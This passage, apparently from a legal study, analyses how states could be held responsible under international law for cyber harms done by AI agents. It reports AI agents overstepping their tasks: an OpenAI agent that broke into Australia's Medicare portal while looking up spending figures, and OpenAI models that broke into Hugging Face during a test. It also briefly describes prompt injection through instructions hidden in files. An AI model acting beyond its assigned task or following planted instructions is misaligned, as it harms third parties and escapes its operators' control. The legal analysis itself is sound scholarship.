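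Only the criminal gang's case depends on which of the two control tests applies. If A only funded the gang, it would meet neither test. If A also bought the gang access to a model without safeguards, it would still not have effective control, because the Tallinn Manual treats supplying malware as general support. A loose ring of hackers who rent tools from one another might not be organised enough to meet the Tadić test.

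A could still be responsible for the funding itself. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that paying the contras was an unlawful intervention, even though their abuses were not acts of the United States. B could make the same argument if A had paid the gang in order to coerce B. But B's claim would then be for the payments, not directly for the attack, and B would have to show that the payments had led to the burnt-out pumps.

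The accident in the stray-agent case is not A's act, because the developer's staff were running a test, nobody in government told them to attack B, and no law gave them public authority. A regulates the company, but a general power to shut down a product is not control of a particular break-in. If the developer were a state laboratory, Article 4 would apply and the accident would be A's act.

B therefore has no claim against A for the attack itself if a private developer caused it by accident. B may still have a separate claim if A breached its duty of due diligence.

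### Adopting an attack or helping another state with one

The accident could also become A's act afterwards. Under Article 11, a private act becomes a state's act to the extent that the state "acknowledges and adopts" it. The best-known example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The ICJ found that the militants had not been acting for Iran when they broke in. But Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, then approved the occupation and decreed that it should continue, which made it Iran's act from then on.

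The AI equivalent would be a government that learned of a stray agent inside B's water utility and decided to keep the access for its own use. The test is strict, so praising the hackers would not be enough, and neither would anonymous officials' remarks to reporters. The Tallinn Manual's example of what would be enough is a state that uses its own cyber forces to protect private hackers so that their operation can continue as the state's.

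Because the standard is strict, a home state can warn B, explain that one of its companies is to blame and help with repairs without adopting the attack, though it would probably still want a legal review of the message before sending it.

Under Article 16, if A knowingly helps country C to commit a wrongful act, A is responsible for its help, provided that the act would also have been wrongful if A had done it. A would fit this description if its intelligence agency gave C an unguarded copy of a model, knowing that C planned to attack B's water supply. According to the commission's commentary, A must also intend to make the wrongful act easier.

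In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin (2023) applies the article to coalitions and exports. One state might supply an ally with AI-generated lists of possible targets, on the understanding that people will check them. If the ally keeps attacking the wrong targets because nobody checks the lists, and the supplier knows this but keeps sending them, the supplier may be responsible for its help.

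Article 16 doesn't cover a developer that sells to C's military without A's involvement, because the developer is not a state. It also doesn't cover A's help for a criminal gang. A home state is therefore unlikely to be responsible under Article 16 unless its own officials took part in the supply and knew what the buyer intended.

### Whether autonomy breaks the link

The example so far treats the agent like any other tool. Some lawyers doubt that this approach will always work, because an agent chooses steps that its users did not plan or understand.

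In a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), Haataja argues that autonomy makes very little difference to attribution, because people exercise their control over an agent in advance, when they set its goal and limits. If a military unit's agent does something unexpected, Article 7 still makes the state responsible as long as the official was acting in an official capacity. The state is also responsible when a contractor uses an agent on its instructions, because those instructions become the agent's goal and whatever the agent does in pursuit of that goal is incidental to the mission.

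Haataja considers whether a state could avoid responsibility for its AI agents by making them legal persons. It could not, because people acting for the state would still have created the agents and given them their tasks.

This argument is hard to fault for state organs, but for contractors it depends partly on the claim that an agent "cannot act contrary to its programming", which fits today's agents poorly. Developers train language models instead of writing out their behaviour, and users give them goals in ordinary language, which the models can misread or ignore. The OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, so one can at least connect the break-in to a task that people had set. An attack would be harder to call incidental to the mission if the agent had abandoned its task to pursue something unrelated.

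A state could then argue that it is no more responsible for the agent's attack than for a bank robbery a contractor commits on the way to work. The best answer is that the conduct of the contractor who used the agent was launching it, and the state ordered that launch. This answer holds even if the agent disobeyed its instructions, and it is close to what Haataja says elsewhere in the chapter.

Boutin sees attribution as more difficult. A state can act only through people, so a breach can be attributed to it only if some human act or omission contributed. An operator who formally approves an AI system's recommendations without time to assess them may have no real influence on the result, and Boutin thinks the operator's conduct may then be too weak a basis for attribution.

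Boutin still holds the state responsible, but through the conduct of the commanders and officials who decided to deploy the system and set its limits, rather than that of the operator. Other scholars think this step is unnecessary, since everything that armed forces do officially is the state's act anyway. In the water utility example, both approaches make A responsible for its military unit.

Private development complicates this. Boutin includes developers among the people whose decisions increasingly shape what a system does. Developers in a state laboratory work for the state, but those of a licensed model work for a company. A might argue that the pumps burnt out because the company trained the model poorly, not because of anything A's officers decided. That argument should fail on Boutin's test, because the officers' decision to use the model also contributed to the damage.

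Boutin adds that a state buying military AI must check whether the system can comply with international law, and that "wilful blindness" is no excuse. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires a legal review of weapons, although the United States has not ratified that protocol. An army that used an untested commercial model could therefore be in breach before the model did any damage.

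A state's intention matters more for breach than for attribution, and only under some rules. Haataja imagines an "AI Stuxnet" that works out for itself how to disrupt Iran's centrifuges. If it also wrecked equipment in another country, the state that launched it could have used force there without meaning to. It would not have violated the non-intervention rule there, because it did not intend to coerce that country. If A's unit had sent its agent into the water utility only to spy, A could still have breached the ban on force or B's sovereignty when the agent burned out the pumps. In this respect, those binding rules are stricter than the UN's voluntary norm on critical infrastructure, which covers only intentional damage.

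Marques, a doctoral researcher at Leeds Law School, argued in March 2026 that AI makes relying on intention increasingly unworkable. If even a model's designers can't explain what it did, a court may be unable to establish whether anyone intended the result. Marques would base responsibility on effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability, so a state that deploys an agent without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision would be responsible for the predictable results.

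On this view, a state also can't excuse an attack by saying that its AI was manipulated in a known way. Suppose B hides instructions in its files, and A's agent reads them and attacks a hospital in a third country. A should have guarded against this because the trick is well known. Marques thinks only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation.

This approach would help an injured state where it would otherwise have to prove intention. But a foreseeability test could also help the attacker. At present, B doesn't have to show that A could have foreseen what the agent used by A's soldiers would do. If courts required that, A could reply that nobody can predict such a complex model. The reply would sound more plausible the less A had learned about the model before using it. Foreseeability is more useful for deciding how much of the damage A must pay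 for, where lawyers already use it to exclude remote consequences.

### Identifying the attacker is a separate problem

B can use these rules only if it knows who ran the agent. Governments often use "attribution" both for finding this out and for the legal rule, which confuses the two. Mikanagi, an official in Japan's foreign ministry, distinguishes them and shows how a victim can identify who ran the agent and still struggle to apply the rule.

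Mikanagi's main example is a 172-page FBI affidavit from 2018 against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. It linked the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the 2016 attack on the Bangladesh Bank and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware through shared email accounts, internet addresses and similar code. Mikanagi thinks the evidence, if a court accepted all of it, would largely establish which equipment the attackers used and who they were. It would be harder to prove that the North Korean government had instructed or controlled them in each operation.

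International courts allow an injured state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the accused state controls the territory where the evidence is located, although the facts must point logically to a single conclusion. Graver accusations need stronger proof, and Mikanagi infers from this that a claim that a state violated sovereignty should need less proof than a claim that it used force.

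A commercial AI developer may hold evidence that investigators of older attacks never had, including the operators' account records and the tasks they gave the agent. This evidence could show that somebody told the agent to attack the water utility, but it would not usually show what a government had told that person. With an open-weight model, the developer may have no records.

Developers' public reports tend to leave the same gap. Anthropic concluded in November 2025 that the Chinese state sponsored the group that had misused Claude, but sponsorship is not a legal category. If the hackers were intelligence officers, their acts were China's under Article 4, and an injured government would not need to prove control. If they were contractors, it would need evidence of instructions, direction or effective control. If China had only paid them, the intrusions would probably not be China's acts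 at all.

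## What a state must do to stop private AI from harming other countries

In the water utility example, a private developer in country A accidentally caused the damage in country B, so the damage was not A's act. But if A's government did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, A may have breached its duty of due diligence. That breach would itself be an internationally wrongful act, and B could complain about it.

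A claim that a state failed to act avoids the argument over instructions and control. *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) explains that the injured state is complaining about the missing measures, not the cyber operation. Parliaments, ministries and regulators are state organs, so their inaction counts as the state's. The injured state would have to prove only that the other state owed it a duty to act and did too little. That is still hard to prove, because governments disagree about whether the duty covers cyber operations, and lawyers disagree about whether it starts before an attack.

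### From a minefield to the climate

In its Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, the ICJ said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory "to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States". In October 1946, two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu strait, and more than 40 sailors had died. The court never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible because Albania had watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the minefield, and it had warned nobody.

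The court did not presume that a state knows about everything on its territory. Britain had to prove that Albania knew, although it could do so by inference. A country attacked by a foreign company's AI agent would have the same burden of proof.

Other cases concern pollution. Fumes from a private smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada was responsible for the damage although it did not run the smelter. In 2010 the ICJ ruled in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant environmental damage to its neighbours, and must enforce its rules as well as pass them.

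The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) contains the court's most detailed account of the duty. The General Assembly had asked the court what states must do about climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and judges give them a lot of weight.

The court said a state must have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover private operators as well as public ones. If a state fails to regulate a company's emissions, the wrongful act is that failure, so the emissions themselves don't have to be attributed to the state. The court placed no duties on the companies. According to a University of Auckland commentary, the court paid fairly little attention to private actors, which keeps the focus on governments.

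Taken together, the cases suggest five things that an injured state would have to show:

- Authority: the activity took place on the other state's territory, or under its jurisdiction or control.
- Knowledge: the state knew of the danger, or should have known. Lawyers call these actual and constructive knowledge.
- Seriousness: the harm, or the risk of it, was bad enough. In environmental law it must be "significant", which means more than detectable but not necessarily severe.
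- Capacity: the state could have done something about it. Courts expect more of rich and well-organised states.
- Reasonable steps: the state did less than it should have. It has to try, but it doesn't have to succeed.

Most of this law comes from disputes about mines, fumes and rivers. Whether it also applies to software is a separate argument.

### The Tallinn rules and the UN norm

Rule 6 of the second edition of the Tallinn Manual, published in 2017, requires a state to exercise due diligence to stop anyone from using its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its government's control, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The manual presents both rules as existing law.

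Rule 6 also had to cover private attackers, whom most international law does not bind. The experts therefore asked whether the operation would have been unlawful if the host state had carried it out. Burning out a water utility's pumps would meet this test for unlawfulness, but espionage alone might not. Rule 6 might therefore not cover an AI agent that strayed into a foreign ministry's network and only read documents.

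The UN's voluntary norm, from the 2015 agreement, is weaker. Under it, states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. Read literally, it doesn't cover a private company's accident, because the accident is not an internationally wrongful act. A UN expert group explained in 2021 that the norm creates an expectation that a state will take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end ongoing activity on its territory. The group did not expect states to monitor everything on their networks.

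### Which governments accept a binding duty

The Council of Europe counts 35 states and two international organisations that have published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace. Many of these positions address due diligence. *Cyber Due Diligence* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) collected the statements available at the time and found considerably more support for it than opposition.

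| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Have stated or supported a binding duty | Australia, Austria, Chile, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Guatemala, Guyana, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Peru, Poland, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Have rejected or questioned it, or call it voluntary | Argentina, Canada, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |

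Supporters of the duty define it differently. France says it covers private actors on its territory or under its jurisdiction, which would include an AI company. The Netherlands thinks it applies only if the victim state suffers sufficiently serious consequences. Australia says states must ensure that objects and activities under their sovereignty do not harm other states.

CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn that commissioned the manual, assumes that the duty is binding but acknowledges the controversy. Its *Due diligence* names all five opponents on Chatham House's list except the United States. The US government had described cybersecurity due diligence as an emerging norm in 2011. Canada's position is a little surprising, since the Trail Smelter case arose from a Canadian smelter.

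For a rule on AI developers, which states oppose it matters more than how many do. Customary law requires a general practice that states accept as law, but not unanimity. A state that has consistently objected while a rule was forming can usually stay outside it. The United States, home to several of the leading developers, could argue that it has done so. Coco and de Souza Dias count China as neither a supporter nor an opponent. The countries that most clearly support the duty therefore have few leading developers, though some of them host many data centres.

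### Coco and de Souza Dias's reply

Coco and de Souza Dias think states have due diligence duties in cyberspace even if no separate rule called "cyber due diligence" exists, so governments are wrong to start by debating whether it does. Due diligence is a standard of care that appears in several older duties. Those duties apply to cyber operations by default, because general rules of international law cover new technology unless states agree on an exception.

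Coco and de Souza Dias identify four sets of duties. The Corfu Channel duty and the "no-harm" duty from Trail Smelter are the most relevant to a company's AI agent. The other two require states to protect human rights within their jurisdiction, including against businesses, and to protect civilians and ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. The table compares Coco and de Souza Dias's reading of the general Corfu Channel and no-harm duties with the two texts written for cyberspace.

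| | Corfu Channel duty | No-harm duty | Tallinn rules 6 and 7 | UN norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Acts contrary to another state's rights | Harm across a border, even from lawful activity | Operations that would be unlawful if the host state did them | Internationally wrongful acts |
| Seriousness | No separate threshold | Significant | Serious | No stated threshold |
| Knowledge | Serious risk that the state knew or should have known about | Foreseeable risk, including a small chance of disaster | Operation under way or about to start | Misuse of its territory |
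| Steps before an attack | Basic laws and institutions, then reasonable efforts | The same, with closer monitoring | None, unless an attack is imminent | None stated |
| Status | Binding, but some governments deny that it covers cyber operations | Binding for the environment, disputed elsewhere | Experts' view of existing law | Voluntary |

The no-harm duty would suit stray agents best, because the injured state would only have to show that the break-in caused significant harm across a border, not that it violated the state's sovereignty or any other right. Coco and de Souza Dias would count financial loss, damage to private networks and lost data as harm.

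The argument about defaults is persuasive for the Corfu Channel duty. The court stated that duty in general terms, and its reasoning does not depend on the mines. Governments that want an exception for computers should have to show that states agreed to one. Several governments have repeatedly described the duty as voluntary in cyberspace, and a sceptic can cite those statements as evidence against a binding rule there. But those governments are a minority of the ones that have stated a position, and few of them explain why a state that knowingly shelters hackers should be treated more leniently than one that knowingly leaves mines in a strait.

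The case for applying the no-harm duty to cyberattacks is weaker. The ICJ has applied the duty to the environment, and its climate opinion goes no further, although Coco and de Souza Dias point out that the Trail Smelter tribunal drew on cases about weapons and the treatment of foreigners as well as pollution. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm also cover people and property, but they deal only with physical consequences. The commission said it set this limit to keep the project manageable, but a government sued over stolen data would still cite it in its defence.

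Coco and de Souza Dias also argue that a state breaks the no-harm duty only when it fails to compensate the victim. On that view, a home state could let a domestic company's AI agent wreck a foreign utility and then pay for the damage, without having acted unlawfully. The climate opinion is hard to reconcile with this, because the court treated the failure to regulate as the wrongful act.

### A model trained at home and run abroad

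Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas and runs an agent on rented servers in Ireland, and the agent breaks into a hospital network in Japan. Ireland has authority over the servers and should have them shut down once it knows about the attack. But Ireland may know nothing about the model and had no say in how the company tested it.

The position of the United States depends on which duty applies. Tallinn's Rule 6 covers a state's territory and infrastructure under its government's control, and private servers in Ireland are neither for the United States. If engineers in California launched the agent, the rule would probably apply, because the operation began on American territory. If the company's Irish staff launched it, Japan would have to argue that training a model in Texas amounts to using Texas for the attack. That is a weak argument, because the training produced a tool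 with many possible uses.

Japan would do better with the no-harm duty, which covers activities under a state's jurisdiction, including developing and testing a model, wherever the model later runs. Fossil fuels are a useful comparison, because much of the damage from a country's oil comes when somebody else burns it, often abroad. In its climate opinion, the court still listed producing fossil fuels and granting exploration licences among the conduct that could put a state in breach. It also mentioned the need to assess possible "downstream effects" of individual projects.

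The comparison with oil works well when a developer runs its own agent, because one company controls the training and the test. It is weaker when a customer misuses a model, because everyone expects buyers of oil to burn it, while a criminal who uses a model to rob a bank breaks the developer's rules and the law. The developer's home state might still have to require safeguards against foreseeable misuse, but it would be much harder to blame the state if a user got around good safeguards.

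Any duty covering an open-weight model would have to apply mainly to the decision to publish it, because the home state has hardly any authority over the copies afterwards.

### What the government knew

Governments now learn a lot about models by testing them, sometimes before release. Britain's AISI published its results for the two Astra models, and a voluntary American framework offers the government early access to leading models. A home state that has seen a model break into a hardened network can hardly claim later that it did not know the model was dangerous.

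On the Tallinn experts' view, the United States would have no duty to act merely because it knew that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a company network. It would need to know, or have reason to know, that somebody was using the model against another country or was about to. Under the no-harm duty, however, knowledge of the risk is enough. The ICJ said in 2025 that the standard of care rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, and that new scientific knowledge can raise it further. If a government's tests showed that a model tended to leave its test environment, the government would have to find out what the developer was doing about it.

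One government may also know what a model can do while another has authority over its developer. AISI tested models from an American company, so Britain knew what they could do, while the United States had the power to restrict them. Britain's knowledge doesn't automatically count as America's, but once AISI published the results, any American regulator could read them, and a court could fairly conclude that the United States should have known. If Britain found something too dangerous to publish, a private warning to Washington would have the same effect.

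If test results bring a heavier duty, a cautious legal adviser could advise a government against testing. The Corfu Channel duty leaves some room for such advice. Coco and de Souza Dias do not think it obliges a state to look for misuse of its territory, although the state must have the basic institutions through which it would normally learn of it.

The climate opinion leaves states much less room to plead ignorance. A state must actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge a risk, and it breaches its duty if it ignores "plausible indications" of danger. Constructive knowledge also limits the advantage of ignorance, because a state is treated as knowing what it should have known. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a government with a leading developer on its territory could not credibly say that such an accident was unforeseeable.

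A government could still benefit from deliberate ignorance where the danger is specific to one model and nobody outside the company has seen it. A treaty could remove that incentive by making government testing compulsory, so that every home state would have the same information. Testing also helps a government legally. Because the duty concerns conduct, a record that officials tested a model, found a problem and made the developer fix it would be an excellent defence if something else went wrong. A government that finds a serious problem and does nothing is in the worst position.

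### How bad the harm must be, and what counts as enough

Many accidents with AI agents would not be serious enough to trigger a state's duty. No duty would apply, for example, if an agent sent a false form to a foreign government website and staff deleted it the next morning. Burnt-out pumps at a water utility would clearly be serious enough. It is less clear whether stolen records or expensive investigations would be. For a breach like that of Australia's Medicare portal, the answer would depend on what the agent took or changed.

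A state must consider the risk of harm as well as the harm that actually occurs. In the International Law Commission's work on prevention, the relevant risks can include a small chance of disaster or a large chance of significant harm. A government can't assume that a practice is acceptable because it has caused no harm so far. If a developer keeps testing its best hacking model on machines connected to the internet, the home state should consider what would happen if the model reached a hospital or spread as NotPetya did.

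Small harms might also add up. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the ICJ accepted that many activities, each insignificant by itself, could together create a risk of significant harm, even if each state's share was hard to work out. An injured country could make a similar argument about thousands of small thefts committed using one company's model, but its evidence would be much weaker than for climate change, where scientists can estimate every country's emissions.

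Capacity to act is the easiest element to prove against the main home states of AI developers. The export-control directive against Anthropic showed that the United States can withdraw a model. A poor country that hosts a data centre has less expertise and may be able to do little more than disconnect a server after a warning. The ICJ said that limited means can lower the standard a state must meet but cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption.

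The last element, reasonable steps, is the least settled. The ICJ's list for environmental risks includes legislation, enforcement, monitoring, assessment of the risk in advance, and warnings to other states where these are needed. Adapted to AI, this might mean that a home state should:

- require developers to test models for hacking ability and to keep those tests away from outside systems
- require prompt reports when an agent gets out
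- give a regulator enough staff and legal power to check the reports and stop a dangerous test
- warn any country that an escaped agent has reached

Voluntary standards could help define what due diligence requires, because the ICJ said that the relevant standards may come from non-binding norms as well as treaties. A court could therefore look at the European code of practice, or perhaps the leading companies' own safety frameworks, to see what careful people in the field already do. A government that required much less would have to explain why. This gives the companies some influence over the legal standard, and they might write weaker frameworks if they expected courts to use them.

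The United States could point to California's SB 53 as evidence that it regulates its developers, since international law treats the laws of a country's regions as part of the country's conduct. An injured state would reply that SB 53 leaves too much to the companies. That reply has some force, especially if a federal rule on test security would have prevented the accident. EU members would be in a stronger position because the AI Act includes enforcement powers. None of these states would be in breach simply because an accident happened.

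### Rules in advance or a response to an attack

The most important disagreement for AI is probably whether a state must regulate before anything has gone wrong. The Tallinn experts rejected a general duty to prevent future cyber operations and limited Rule 6 to operations that were under way or, at most, imminent. An older version of the CCDCOE page likewise says that due diligence does not include a duty of prevention. On this view, a home state could leave its developers unregulated and still comply with the law if it acted quickly once it learned of an attack.

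The experts reasoned that cyberattacks are frequent and fast, and that a government trying to prevent them all would have to watch everybody's internet traffic, which would be impossible and a threat to privacy. Coco and de Souza Dias answer that the duty depends on what each state can do and never requires the impossible. They say that sharing information about threats will often be enough. They also argue that a state can't make any effort without some laws and institutions, so it has an earlier duty to set up a minimum of both. They read recent practice as suggesting that this minimum includes adequate cybercrime laws.

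The Tallinn experts' reasons for limiting a state's duty to stopping attacks are much less convincing when applied to a handful of AI developers. A regulator can inspect the leading laboratories without reading anyone's email. The experts' worry about speed is actually a reason to require prevention as well. If an agent moved as fast against a real target as the quickest did in AISI's hardest test, its home government might not learn of the attack until it was too late to stop it.

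These are good reasons to want a duty to regulate in advance, but they do not prove that one exists. The ICJ has clearly recognised such a duty for the environment. The Tallinn experts considered recognising one for cyber operations and declined, so an injured state would be asking a court to go further than they did. A court might well do so in a case about a large developer and a foreseeable accident. Until one does, a home state can reasonably say that the law is uncertain.

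Coco and de Souza Dias note that a state breaches the Corfu Channel duty only when the harmful act happens. Japan's diplomats could complain about lax US supervision of a laboratory that had never caused an accident, but Japan could not sue until harm occurred.

Compensation would be another obstacle, because the injured state has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the omission and its loss. In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre, the ICJ held that the killings were not Serbia's act, but that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did nothing. The court awarded no compensation, since nobody had shown that Serbia's efforts would have averted the massacre. Similarly, a country whose utility was damaged by an escaped AI agent would have to show that proper regulation would have contained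 it. That could be fairly easy if the developer had ignored an obvious precaution, such as disconnecting a test machine from the internet, but very difficult if the agent had escaped in a way no inspector would have expected.

### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI development. They write about the risk of human extinction from AI, not about cyberattacks, but if they are right, their argument could also cover dangerous hacking models.

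Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. Under its best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle has spread to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and that it has become a general principle of international law that also covers AI.

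Druzin and colleagues also consider the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private businesses. A state can breach this duty even if nobody has died. In a case about rising seas, the committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. Druzin and colleagues conclude that a state must assess the threat from AI and regulate those who develop it, whether public or private.

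Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. Some think it permits but does not require a government to regulate an uncertain risk. Others think it applies only to the environment, and in 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body found that it had no authoritative formulation outside that field. Druzin and colleagues would like developers to have to prove that their products are safe before selling them, but they accept that this version of the principle has too little international support. The ICJ declined to shift the burden of proof in the pulp mills case.

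Critics of the principle also object that it would sacrifice known benefits to avoid speculative dangers. That objection has some force against a rule based on extinction, where experts disagree about whether the danger exists. It has much less force against a rule on hacking, because AISI has measured models' ability to hack and models have already broken into outside systems by accident. Ordinary due diligence already covers foreseeable harm, so a government does not need a special principle for uncertain risks when the risk is this well documented. The argument that states already have a duty to act is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for extinction, the subject Druzin and colleagues chose.

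The argument still has to be extended from environmental harm to harm done through computers. The ICJ's climate opinion helps a little, since the court described precaution as a guide to what due diligence requires, but it was again discussing environmental harm.

Human rights law avoids this problem because it protects people from any kind of threat. The right to life would apply to an attack on a hospital or a water supply, but not to the serious financial losses mentioned in the Beijing scientists' red line. The right to privacy would be more relevant to stolen medical records. A helpful precedent is *Tătar v. Romania*, a 2009 case about industrial hazards, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess the risks properly and inform the public.

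Human rights claims are difficult here because the victims of a stray agent may live in another country. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be held responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on their territory. The United States does not accept that court's jurisdiction and has long maintained that the main treaty on civil and political rights does not protect people outside US territory. China has signed that treaty but never ratified it. A claim would have its best chance against a European government, which could probably cite the AI Act in its defence.

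## What recent incidents show about which duty would have worked

Between August 2025 and October 2026, companies and governments disclosed enough real incidents to test the three rules. Most involved stray agents. In two others, a group apparently working for a government and a criminal working for money each misused a commercial model. There is almost no public record of a state's own forces deliberately using an agent.

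### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to find figures on how much Australia spends on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

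The break-in happened early on June 19 in Canberra, when it was still June 18 in California. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), dates it to July 18, which is probably an error.

Researchers use the portal to look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. An OpenAI spokesperson says in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that the company's models reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, also listed parts of the portal's program files and settings, and a small test file the AI agent had created on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Richard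 Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public.

The harm was slight, and the delays caused more anger than the data did. The agent did not cross the red line as the Beijing scientists worded it, because nobody suffered serious financial loss or equivalent harm.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
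|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 11 | OpenAI discovers the break-in | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security team finds the email | 85 |
| September 15 | The team confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 89 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 93 |
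| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 98 |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. The Australian government had not detected the breach, so it might never have come to light without that later and much more conspicuous accident. On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, five weeks after another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal.

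OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, finds this hard to excuse, since the company had roughly 75 employees in Australia, had retained a lobbying firm there since July, and had previously coordinated announcements with ministers' offices. Marles had also met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before the email arrived, though he did not know how much Altman knew at the time. Australia was also responsible for some of the delay, because the email sat unread for almost 36 hours and then took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office.

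### Australia's response and the missing claim

Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. Albanese phoned Altman to complain while both were in New York for the UN General Assembly, where Altman and other AI executives had just asked governments to regulate them. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal controls (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The company also conceded to the committee that its initial responses "fell short", in the words of Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

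The government gave its main response on November 10. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies. They plan an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching mandatory security obligations, refusing independent checks of their models, or failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". The review also suggested changes to the criminal law. The full review has not been published, apparently for national security reasons, so any findings about how the agent behaved or why nobody in Canberra noticed are still secret.

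These measures all target companies. Australia does not appear to have made a legal claim against the United States. According to the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, nobody has suggested that Washington ordered the intrusion, and the alliance between the two countries is likely to shape Australia's response.

A claim against the United States would have been weak anyway. Australia accepts a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace, but the United States does not. The data was not very sensitive, so the harm might not have been serious enough to support a claim. The timing also helps the United States. The breach came about three weeks before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, when a government could still say with some plausibility that it had not expected a company's research assistant to break into a foreign ministry's website. That defence would be much less credible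 for a breach in December.

### Which duty would have helped Australia

Only OpenAI could have prevented the break-in, so a duty on developers is the obvious candidate, but several of the proposed duties would not have covered this agent. A rule on how companies test hacking ability would not have applied, because OpenAI had asked for spending figures, not an attack. A rule that began at a high capability threshold might not have applied either, because a fairly modest agent can get past weak security, and Marles compared the portal's security to a fence that was not "particularly high".

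Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That works for a hacking exercise with simulated targets. It is awkward for an agent that has to look things up online, although a developer could give it a stored copy of the web, or let it read pages without sending anything except ordinary requests. A more general duty would be to monitor every internal agent that can reach outside systems, whatever its task, but this would be expensive, as OpenAI found when it extended its monitoring in August.

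A deadline for warning the victim would have been less burdensome. If OpenAI had been required to warn Australia within 72 hours of discovering the break-in, the same period as in New York's new law, Australia would have known by August 14 instead of September 10. That would have saved 27 of the 84 days. But OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in, and no reporting deadline can shorten that. Existing American laws also don't entitle the victim to a warning, because companies report incidents to California or New York, not to the foreign agency whose server was damaged.

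A rule for deploying states would have done nothing, since no state had sent the agent.

The home-state rule in the illustrative treaty text would have entitled Australia to a warning and compensation, but it would have allowed the warning to come late. The text gives the home state 72 hours to issue a warning, counted from when it learns of the incident. It would normally learn of the incident from the developer, and the text sets no deadline for the developer to report. OpenAI could have waited until September 10 to tell Washington, and Washington could have told Australia two days later and still complied. The licence in point 3 would need to set a short deadline for the developer to report, and the government's deadline would need to start running at the same time as the developer's.

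The payment rule would have been hard to apply because, when Stone asked what the incident had cost Australia in staff time, outside help and postponed work, nobody could say. A government that wants compensation has to start counting hours on the first day. Stone adds that the companies hold almost all the evidence an affected organisation needs to understand what happened. Australia's ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on September 22, twelve days after the email. A duty to hand over records would probably have helped them more than the money.

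### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, and the victim was another company.

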